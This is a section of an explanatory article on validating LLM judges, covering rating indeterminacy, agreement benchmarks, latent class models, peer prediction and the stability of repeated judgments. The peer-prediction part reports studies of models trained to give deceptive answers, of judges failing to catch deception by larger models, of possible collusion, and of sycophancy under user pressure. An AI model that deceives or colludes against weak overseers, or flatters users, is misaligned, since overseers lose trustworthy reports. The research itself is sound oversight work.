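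### When a rater finds several ratings reasonable

Raters can also seem to disagree when they hold the same view, as when the ten raters in the earlier example had to choose between two replies they all found reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of their work on gold labels.

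Suppose that 100 raters are forced to choose between two replies, and 70 choose the reply that favours delaying while 30 choose the one that favours accepting. This split could arise because 70 find only delaying reasonable and 30 find only accepting reasonable. It could also arise if all 100 find both reasonable and 70 lean slightly towards delaying. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many patterns of opinion can produce the same set of forced choices.

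Their remedy is the response set, in which raters tick every option they consider reasonable. The researcher calculates the share of raters who ticked each option. In the first case, the shares are 70% for delaying and 30% for accepting, and in the second, both are 100%. The LLM judge also gives several response sets for each item, and the researcher adds up the squared differences between its shares and the human ones.

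| Judge | Error if raters each accept one reply | Error if all raters accept both |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both replies | 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 | 0 |
| Accepts only delaying | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 | 1 |

The second judge is better in the first case and much worse in the other, and a researcher who has only the forced choices cannot tell which case applies.

In the published study, Guerdan and colleagues used nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. The judges that scored best on the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. They describe the method in an earlier version of the study, which used eight LLMs. They picked the top judge under each measure of agreement, then checked how well it did two practical tasks: deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs had some property. When the judges rated the fluency of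 summaries, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

These mistakes arise because judges differ in how they choose when more than one answer seems reasonable. When rating fluency, some LLMs would also have accepted the positive answer in about 10% of the cases where they picked the negative one, and others in 53%. If human raters choose in yet another way, a judge can share their opinions and still lose points.

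The size of the penalty for real raters is uncertain, because Guerdan and colleagues simulated response sets from existing forced choices instead of collecting them from people. They varied how often a person who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and the usual measures did worse as this became more common. Researchers can address the problem with little extra work by adding a clearly defined option for "both are reasonable", or by collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small sample of items. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose judges almost as well as complete response sets did.

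Response sets would help less where raters reject each other's answers. Nobody asked C whether a 4 for boundaries would also have been reasonable, but C's comments suggest that C would usually have said no. Response sets also don't help when raters all make the same mistake. If no rater notices that a reply contains advice to resign before the contract arrives, all of them may tick it as reasonable.

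### Agreeing with people as well as people agree with each other

Researchers often consider an LLM judge validated once it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, reports a kappa of 0.71 between human annotators and its judge of undesirable AI behaviour, compared with 0.76 between the annotators. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge "human-like" if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test that compares the LLM with each annotator in turn and accepts it as a replacement if it does well enough against at least half of them, with some allowance for its lower cost.

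If people's scores are noisy, no judge can match them perfectly, so human agreement seems a fairer target than 100%. Omar and colleagues found that a test of this kind works when an answer key exists. They take three human ratings per item, replace one with the LLM's, and check whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha). On a set of images with known labels, nine combinations of LLM and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across 20 datasets and 18 LLMs, judges passed in only 71 of 201 cases (35.3%).

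Agreement between judges and people can be compared with agreement among people only if both are measured against the same kind of target, such as a single person's scores. In one part of their study, Mukherjee and colleagues had scores from five LLM judges and three people for how well answers met checkable requirements. Scores from pairs of people correlated at 0.474, and scores from a judge and a single person at 0.418. The same judges correlated at 0.519 with the average of the three people's scores, which is higher than the figure for pairs of people only because the average is less noisy than one person's scores. The average has a reliability of 0.73 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the attenuation formula predicts the rise from 0.418: 0.418 × √(0.73 / 0.474) ≈ 0.519.

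*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes this kind of mismatched comparison. It compares how well the judges agree with the merged labels of five experts to how well pairs of experts agree with each other, and concludes that the judges are fit for use at scale. That conclusion may well be right, since the judges' kappas with individual experts were also high, at 0.66 to 0.88. The mismatch matters more in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support. It compares a figure of 0.84 for a group of five LLM judges with a human ceiling of about 0.45. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the combined ratings of five people who agreed with each other at 0.45 would have a reliability of 0.80. The 0.84 also measures only how well the LLMs agree with each other. Huang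 and colleagues put the alignment between judges and people at only about 0.40 on real support conversations.

Agreement among LLM judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges scored the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning with an alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for three human annotators. Yet each judge correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern when judges and people rated whether the language of an answer was acceptable. Pairs of judges correlated at 0.356 and pairs of people at 0.357, but judges and people correlated at only 0.207, or 58% of the human level. On the checkable requirements, the judges reached 88% of the human level.

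If human raters barely agree, almost any judge will meet the standard. Suppose their alpha is 0.09. Replacing one of three raters with random answers makes two of the three pairwise comparisons random, so alpha falls by about two-thirds, to 0.03. The test of Omar and colleagues allows a drop of 0.091, so this random judge would pass. In their simulations, random judges began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they advise using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. The psychiatrists' alpha reached 0.2 on only one factor, active listening.

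Raters who agree closely can still share the same errors. Take again the imaginary raters who respond equally to quality and warmth and correlate with each other at 0.5. A perfect judge of quality and a judge that measured only warmth would each correlate with any one of these raters at 0.5, matching the human level. A judge that combined quality and warmth as the raters do would score higher, at 0.71. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits every test that relies on human ratings, although in their simulation of it, fewer than 5% of the judges that were noisier than people passed.

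A judge that passes such a test can reasonably replace the people in the comparison if there was good reason to trust them. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) advises anyone who uses an LLM judge to ask what the scoring criteria miss and whose values they contain, because correlation with a reference covers only one aspect of validity. To tell the judge that scores quality from the one that scores warmth in the replies about the job, a researcher would need evidence beyond agreement, such as pairs in which the warmer reply is known to be worse.

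## Estimating each judge's accuracy from patterns of agreement

Agreement alone cannot reveal a shared liking for warmth, but statisticians can calculate each judge's accuracy using only the judges' verdicts if their errors are conditionally independent. This means that among items with the same correct answer, knowing that one judge got an item wrong gives no information about whether another judge did. Judges then agree more often than chance only because they are all tracking the correct answer, so the amount of agreement shows how well they track it.

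### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges read many replies about job offers and call each one good (+1) or bad (−1). We assume that every reply really is one or the other, that half are good, and that each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. A judge's verdict multiplied by the correct answer is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong. We call the average of these products the judge's skill. A judge who is right with probability p has a skill of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who flips a coin.

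Skill is unobservable without an answer key, but anyone can multiply two judges' verdicts on each reply and average the results. If their errors are independent, this average equals the product of their skills:

average product of two judges' verdicts = skill of the first × skill of the second

Suppose the average is 0.48 for judges one and two, 0.40 for one and three, and 0.30 for two and three. (They agree on 74%, 70% and 65% of replies.) Multiplying the two averages that involve judge one and dividing by the third leaves the square of judge one's skill:

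skill of judge one = (0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30)^(1/2) = 0.64^(1/2) = 0.8

Judge one is therefore right (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of the time. Judge two's skill is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and judge three's is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5, so their accuracies are 80% and 75%.

These figures also help settle disputed replies. If judge one calls a reply good and the other two call it bad, the odds that it is good are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 0.75, or a probability of 43%, so the best judge's verdict counts almost as much as the other two combined.

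However, 0.64 also has a negative square root. Skills of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5 give the same three products, but mean that the judges are right 10%, 20% and 25% of the time. The verdicts fit both solutions equally well, so choosing between them requires assuming that the judges beat chance. Researchers build in this assumption in various ways. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of LLM judges, identifies the hidden classes by choosing the labelling that agrees better with the majority vote. The assumption is hardly controversial for a licensed medical test, but it is less secure for judges of personal advice.

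Three judges give three pairwise averages for three unknown skills, so the equations almost always have a solution, even when the judges' errors aren't independent. Four judges give six averages for four skills, which allows a limited check of whether the errors are independent.

### Doctors, diagnostic tests and villagers

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a general version of the method in 1979. It allows more than two classes, which need not be equally common, and it gives each judge a "confusion matrix", a table of how often that judge gives each verdict for each correct answer. The computer starts from a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each judge's confusion matrix as if the guess were right, then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item, much as in the 43% calculation above. It repeats these two steps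 until the estimates barely change. Statisticians call models with hidden categories like these latent class models.

Medical researchers often have only two tests for a disease and no perfect test to check them against. Two tests give only one average product, which isn't enough to determine its two factors, since 0.48 could be 0.8 × 0.6 or 0.96 × 0.5. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, solved this by applying both tests to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population yields three frequencies (both tests positive, only the first positive, only the second positive), and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: the disease rate in each population, each test's sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) and each test's specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative).

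*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) points out that the method requires the tests' errors to be independent and each test to work equally well in both populations. Someone with two judges of advice could use the method on replies from a weak model and a strong one. But the strong model's mistakes may be subtler, in which case the judges would miss more of them and the estimates would be wrong.

Two judges can also be enough if people supply some of the answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid-Skene method to combine two LLM classifiers of programmers' comments, starting from 400 comments that people had labelled.

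Anthropologists developed a closely related model. A visitor who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious doesn't know the local answers or which villagers know them best. Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory for this problem in 1986. In its simplest form, each villager knows the local answer to some share of the questions and guesses the rest. That share is the same quantity as skill in the three-judge example. Judge one would know 80% of the answers and guess half of the other 20% correctly, which again gives 90% accuracy. The theory also includes a check on whether a single set of answers accounts for most of the agreement. If it doesn't, the villagers may belong to two groups with different beliefs.

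*Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory* (Weller and Mann, 1997) applied consensus theory to raters of elbow X-rays and compared its estimates with the patients' follow-up results. It also applied the theory to 1,200 simulated data sets. When the raters were highly competent, the estimates were accurate even if the raters leaned towards one diagnosis.

In the anthropological version, "correct" means correct according to the culture, so if villagers all agree that an illness is contagious, that counts as the correct answer even when it isn't contagious. This makes the method useful for learning what experienced advisers as a group would approve of, but much less useful for learning which advice leaves people better off.

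### Similarity to other judges

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) offers a shortcut for yes-or-no questions, which is to measure how often each judge agrees with the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they are right with probabilities p and q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). As long as q is above 0.5, a higher p means more agreement. In the three-judge example, judge one agrees with the others on 72% of replies on average, judge two on 69.5% and judge three on 67.5%, which matches the order of their accuracies.

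Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four existing data sets for which they had the correct answers.

| Task | Judges | Cases | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting breast cancer | 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 40 dermatologists | 108 images | 0.83 |
| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 events | 0.84 |
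| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 questions | 0.84 |

Accurate people made similar judgments, while inaccurate people erred in many different ways. People selected for the similarity of their judgments on one set of cases did better than average on new cases.

These are strong results, but in every data set the average judge was well above chance. On what Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked" cases, where the majority is wrong, judges who agreed more with the others were not more accurate. In their simulations, the method still worked, though less well, when judges' decisions were correlated. They acknowledge that it can fail if some groups of judges are more strongly correlated than others, even when the average judge beats chance.

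### When the hidden class is warmth

Now suppose that the three judges of job advice respond only to warmth. They call warm replies good and cool replies bad, with independent errors, and their verdicts match warmth on 90%, 80% and 75% of replies. Their average products are again 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, and the calculation again gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75%. But these are accuracies at detecting warmth, and the researcher can't tell from the verdicts that the hidden class is "warm" rather than "good". If warmth matches quality in 60% of replies, the first judge is right about quality only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, and the other two are right 56% and 55% of the time.

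Adding a better judge does not fix the method. Suppose a fourth judge ignores warmth and is always right about quality, and its verdicts match warmth on 60% of replies. Its average products with the other three judges are then 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10. A skill of 0.2 for the fourth judge fits all three exactly, so the model estimates the perfect judge's accuracy at 60%, the lowest of the four. Ranking judges by similarity produces the same mistake, because the fourth judge agrees least with the others. Both methods fail here even though all four judges do better than chance.

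More replies would only make these wrong figures more precise. Checking the model's fit to the data would not help either, because the model fits perfectly. The researcher needs information from outside the verdicts, such as how the judges treat warm replies with planted flaws.

### Dependence between some of the judges

Usually only some judges share an error, or the judges share it only on some items. This can happen without any common bias. For example, several medical tests may all miss mild cases of a disease, and several judges of advice may all miss a subtle mistake about employment law. Medical statisticians have studied the consequences of shared errors by simulating patients whose true condition they know.

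Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 people. Four were like blood tests for antibodies and tended to err together, and the fifth was like a laboratory culture and erred independently. When the shared errors occurred among infected people, a model that assumed all the tests erred independently underestimated the culture's specificity because the culture differed from the group, as with the fourth judge of advice. The model's 95% intervals for that specificity should have contained the true value in about 95% of the simulations, but did so in 8.3%. Allowing for the shared errors raised that share to 96.9%.

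The independence model still did better than the most obvious alternative, treating the culture as an answer key. That approach made the blood tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points too low, because it counted their correct positives as false positives whenever the culture missed an infection. A latent class model can therefore improve on an imperfect gold label even when its independence assumption is false.

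In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tried to detect dependence from simulated data on four tests, two of which erred together among ill people. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of accuracy, disease rate, sample size and strength of dependence. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, they contained it only about 5% of the time, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

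The usual check compares how often each pair of tests agrees with how often the fitted model predicts they will. The best version of this check found some problem in 74.3% of data sets. But it flagged the two independent tests in 64.9% and the dependent pair in only 12.1%.

The check can point to the wrong pair of tests. In one case, all four tests were 90% accurate, and shared errors raised agreement between the two dependent tests from 82% to 87%. The model nearly matched this, at 86%, by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests. It then predicted 79% agreement between the two independent tests, which actually agreed 82% of the time, so they appeared to be the pair with shared errors. The check worked mainly when the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones.

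Statisticians can add dependence to the model, but they need to know where to add it. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), estimates improved substantially when the model included the correct pairs of dependent tests. When the pairs had to be inferred from the data, the model did reasonably well if tests shared errors only on ill people or only on healthy people, but it often failed to converge when the dependence was more complex.

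### Panels of LLM judges

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* argues that the Dawid-Skene method, which assumes that judges make errors independently, cannot be used for LLM judges because they share so much of their training. Without independence, the verdicts are compatible with a range of accuracies, and a researcher needs outside information to narrow that range.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem on pairs of replies with trusted labels. They ran five small open models with two prompts each, making ten judges, and found an average correlation of 0.206 between the judges' errors. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

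n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Stronger judges were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right on 91% to 93% of pairs from a general benchmark. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 safety pairs, their average accuracy was 71%. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 80% of the time, but the actual majority was right 68% of the time. Some of these shared errors may reflect debatable labels that a good judge would also reject, which is more likely on safety questions than on factual ones.

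Judges can be wrong even when they all agree. If eight independent judges were each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, they would be unanimously wrong about once for every 65,000 times they were unanimously right. But *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when all eight answers LLMs gave to a medical question agreed, as they often did, the shared answer was wrong 13.4% to 22.3% of the time on three benchmarks and 79.0% of the time on a benchmark of expert-level questions.

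Agreement does help identify correct answers in some settings. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across different models to choose among 12 answers from one strong model, and this beat every other practical method on reasoning benchmarks that were not already close to solved. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it chose the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the model's own most frequent answer. Agreement is informative there partly because wrong answers to such problems tend to differ from one another. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) looked at competition problems on which a model's most frequent answer was wrong. The most common wrong answer made up only 20% to 63% of wrong answers, depending on the model. On an easier set of problems it made up 65% to 87%. A judge choosing between two replies about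 a job has only one wrong answer available, so all judges who err choose the same one.

Researchers can sometimes rank models without knowing how accurate the judge is. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them. The share of replies it approves will be 0.3 + 0.5 × the share that are good, so the model with the higher approval rate has the larger share of good replies, and researchers can rank the models without knowing the 0.3 or the 0.5. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works for two-level scores but not, in general, for three or more levels, even with unlimited data. If one model always scores 2 and another scores 1 and 3 equally often, their order depends on how the judge misuses each level. The two-level result also requires the judge to have the same error rates for every model. A judge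 that favours warmth would not meet this condition, because it would approve more of a warm model's bad replies.

### Rewarding honest answers

The methods so far take verdicts as given, but a paid rater may click through without reading, or say what they think the researcher wants. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that use other people's answers to reward a person for reporting honestly. Paying raters just for agreeing with each other would discourage honesty, because a rater with an unusual opinion would earn more by hiding it.

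*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose a large group of counsellors read the two replies about the job.

1. Each counsellor says which reply is better, and estimates what percentage of the group will choose each one.
2. The researcher calculates the share who chose each reply, and the average of the predicted shares. (This is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms.)
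3. Each counsellor receives an information score for their choice, log(actual share / average predicted share).
4. Each counsellor also receives a prediction score, which is highest when their predicted percentages match the actual ones.

Suppose 30% of the counsellors choose "accept" and 70% choose "delay". Those who chose "accept" predicted on average that 40% would choose it, while the others predicted 20%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is about 24.6%, so choosing "accept" scores log(0.30 / 0.246) ≈ 0.20. Choosing "delay" scores about −0.05, even though most of the group chose it, because it was slightly less popular than predicted.

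Counsellors can expect to do best by reporting their real opinion, even if they think it is a minority view, because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A counsellor who favours accepting expects 40% to agree and knows that those who favour delaying will predict a lower figure, so "accept" will probably seem to this counsellor to be more common than the average prediction. A counsellor who favours delaying expects only 20% to choose "accept" and expects the average prediction to be higher than that, so they expect to do worse by switching to "accept".

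The proof requires a large group whose other members answer honestly. It also requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and those beliefs to diverge only because people's own opinions differ. *Collective Revelation* illustrates this assumption with the question of whether one prefers red or white wine. It is as if an independent coin toss fixed each person's taste, and everyone knew how such coins behave. Counsellors with different training may not satisfy this assumption.

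The method has nevertheless worked with people in at least one setting. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments in which participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

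The truth serum removes a reason to lie, but honest answers can still be wrong. If the counsellors sincerely mistake warmth for good advice, the truth serum encourages them to report that mistaken opinion. Someone validating a judge still has to check whether the judge's honest opinions are correct.

A later method, the "surprisingly popular" rule in Prelec (2017), tries to get from honest opinions to correct answers by selecting the answer that receives more votes than the group predicts. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that it isn't expect to be outnumbered, so "no" gets more votes than predicted and the rule selects it. Applied to advice, the rule could favour a minority of counsellors who aren't swayed by a reply's warmth and expect their colleagues to be, but only if such a minority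 exists.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no sign of a dependable minority among LLMs. They gave questions with known answers to five open models, 25 times each, and compared five ways of combining the responses. No method consistently beat a single answer. On a small set of expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, but on other sets it did no better than chance. The models' answers were correlated even when they had to choose A, B, C or D in response to random strings of characters, by as much as 0.35 between some models.

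### Peer prediction with language models

Other researchers have had more success with peer prediction between models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores one model's answer by how much it helps a separate model, the "expert", predict another model's answer to the same question. If reading the first answer raises the expert's probability for the second from 0.2 to 0.4, the first answer's score is log(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ 0.69. An honest, informative answer tends to help because the facts behind it also influence what other models write.

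Qiu and colleagues tested this on 37,079 questions, using the answer keys only to check results. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. Retraining it on peer prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and no special training. In another test, ordinary LLM judges did worse than random guessing at separating honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was a hundredfold.

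This is impressive evidence that a weak model can help expose a strong one that lies. But Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover a participant who deceives alone, and they leave collusion as an open problem. Judges that share a preference for warm advice would have an effect similar to collusion, because one judge's verdict would help predict another's even if neither had noticed the quality of the advice.

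Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They had a model answer each true-or-false question several times while a user pressed the model to accept a particular view. Each response included a prediction of how the others would answer, and the researchers rewarded it with its truth serum score. After this training, which used no answer key, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

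It is less clear that the theory explains the improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues compared four scoring rules, all of which make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no respondent gains by lying if the others are honest. Only the two that reward rarer answers more reduced sycophancy, and one of those two does not ask for predictions. They conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers caused the reduction. They also point out that the hidden quantity in their model is what the LLM believes, which may not be the correct answer. They could compare the two on true-or-false questions, where the gain in accuracy shows that the LLM's beliefs were mostly right. They could not have made this check on the two replies about the job.

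## Stability of repeated judgments

The three psychiatrists scored each reply only once, so nobody could tell how much of their disagreement came from carelessness and how much from their different philosophies. Having the same judge score the same items again, in a test-retest study, helps separate the two, because a difference between two people's philosophies can't explain why one judge gives a reply a 4 and later a 2.

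### People who judge the same item twice

In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. He hid three samples from the same bottle among the 30 wines that each panel of four experts tasted. About 10% of the judges placed all three samples in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If judges of advice are similar, they may be more reliable at rejecting bad replies than at choosing between good ones.

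Wine suits this design because tasters can't easily recognise a sample they have already had. A counsellor who reads the same reply twice in an afternoon will probably recognise it, and may repeat the earlier verdict from memory. If a counsellor repeats 60% of their verdicts from memory and judges the other items afresh, reaching the same verdict on 70% of those, the overall match is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. This makes the counsellor look much more stable than they are. Researchers can reduce this problem by waiting longer between readings, mixing the repeated items with many new ones, or changing names and other incidental details.

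A long wait before the retest also has a drawback, because people change their minds for good reasons. A counsellor who has since watched several couples struggle with living apart might now give a lower score to the reply that favours accepting the job. This would count as instability, although the second score may be better. If a counsellor's scores hardly change over a week but shift over a year, mostly in one direction, a change of mind is more likely than carelessness.

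### Asking an LLM the same question again

An LLM doesn't remember earlier requests unless someone includes them in the new one, so researchers can repeat a question as often as they like. The verdict can still vary, because the model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, though small differences in how servers do the calculation can still change the result.

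In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of replies 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. This rate was about 5% or less for half the pairs, but above 20% for 28% of them. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the servers, but the order of the replies was also shuffled between repeats, which could explain some of them.

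The wording of the instructions mattered too. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both prompts on ten of the pairs. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that validating a model with one prompt does not validate it with another.

Other judges have been less stable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot replies. The most reliable judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

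When a judge's verdicts vary between runs, a single verdict carries limited information, and the attenuation formula quantifies the limit. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges Yagubyan tested, scored individual replies with a reliability of about 0.58. If the variation between runs is random error, a single score cannot correlate with quality at more than √0.58 ≈ 0.76, however good the judge is on average. Averaging ten scores raises the reliability to 0.93 and the limit to 0.97. For choices between two replies, Yagubyan found that a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and that it took the majority of 11 runs to reach 95% agreement. On the 15 least stable pairs, it took 15 runs to reach 90%.

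An unstable judge may still be worth using. If a judge picks the better reply in 70% of runs on every pair, the majority of 11 independent runs will be right about 92% of the time. A judge that always picks the longer reply is stable, but running it repeatedly adds no information. Verdicts can also reasonably vary when two replies are about equally good. Yagubyan chose pairs of good replies, which the judges scored at about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so some of the changing verdicts may mean that neither reply was clearly better.

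Repeating a judgment can only show which answer a judge tends to give. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes from repeated runs of the same judge. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of a set of deliberately tricky comparisons with one vote and 48.2% with five, because it mostly made the same mistakes each time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar problem with scores. Two small judges scored 300 replies three times each and gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the replies. Their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34. The human raters agreed unusually closely with each other, so disagreement among them cannot explain the low correlations.

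### Stable judges that favour a position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears in a comparison. Repeating the question with the replies in the same order won't reveal this bias, but swapping them can. Suppose a judge compares a reply that advises delaying with one that advises accepting, and prefers the advice to delay when it comes first. If the judge still prefers that advice when it comes second, the preference is about the reply. If the judge switches to the advice to accept, its choices show only a preference for whichever reply comes first.

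Norman and colleagues measured stability and position bias together. Their 21 LLM judges, from nine providers, produced about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero in March and April 2026. The researchers compared these judgments with the labels in three benchmarks. The expert preferences and correctness labels described earlier come from two of them, MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The third, RewardBench, has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. On MT-Bench and JudgeBench, most of the judges also repeated every comparison three to five times in both orders.

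The table compares Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two stable but position-biased judges mentioned earlier, with two stronger judges. Self-agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs, and the other figures are the share of verdicts that changed when the replies switched order.

| Judge | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Self-agreement, JudgeBench | Changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
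|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of any judge on both benchmarks, yet swapping the order of the two replies changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench. Someone who chose a judge by retest stability alone would have picked it over Claude Opus 4.6, which was much less sensitive to order and much more accurate.

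Lowering the temperature does not solve this problem. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a measure of how much verdicts depend on order stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 for one judge on the harder of two question sets, at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Order affects more capable judges less. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the replies changed 32% of verdicts from their weakest judge and 12% to 15% from their strongest group. The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This stops position from deciding the winner, but it leaves the researcher with no preference on those pairs.

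Norman and colleagues also show that raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. On MT-Bench, agreement with the human experts was about 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.48. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. The judge could choose either reply or a tie, and they put chance agreement at about a third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78. The other reason is that the 85% leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie. If the kappa includes them, 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all comparisons, which suggests that the judges often picked a winner where the experts saw none.

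The judges' rankings by kappa also changed sharply between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. One reason is that the judges' kappas were close on MT-Bench, from 0.38 to 0.51, so small differences decided their order. On JudgeBench, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also test different abilities, since a judge can be good at predicting which reply people like and bad at finding a mistake in a proof. A few judges did well on all three benchmarks, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first, second and first. For most others, a high rank on one benchmark was weak evidence of a high rank on another. None of the three benchmarks consists of personal advice.

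### When the judge itself changes

Retests a few minutes apart cannot show whether a judge will give the same verdicts next year. Companies replace their models, and a new version can use the scale differently even if it has a similar name. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese-language school essays from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing one version of Mistral Small with the next changed 59% of the research proposals selected as the top 30%. The new version tied 93% of the proposals at a single score.

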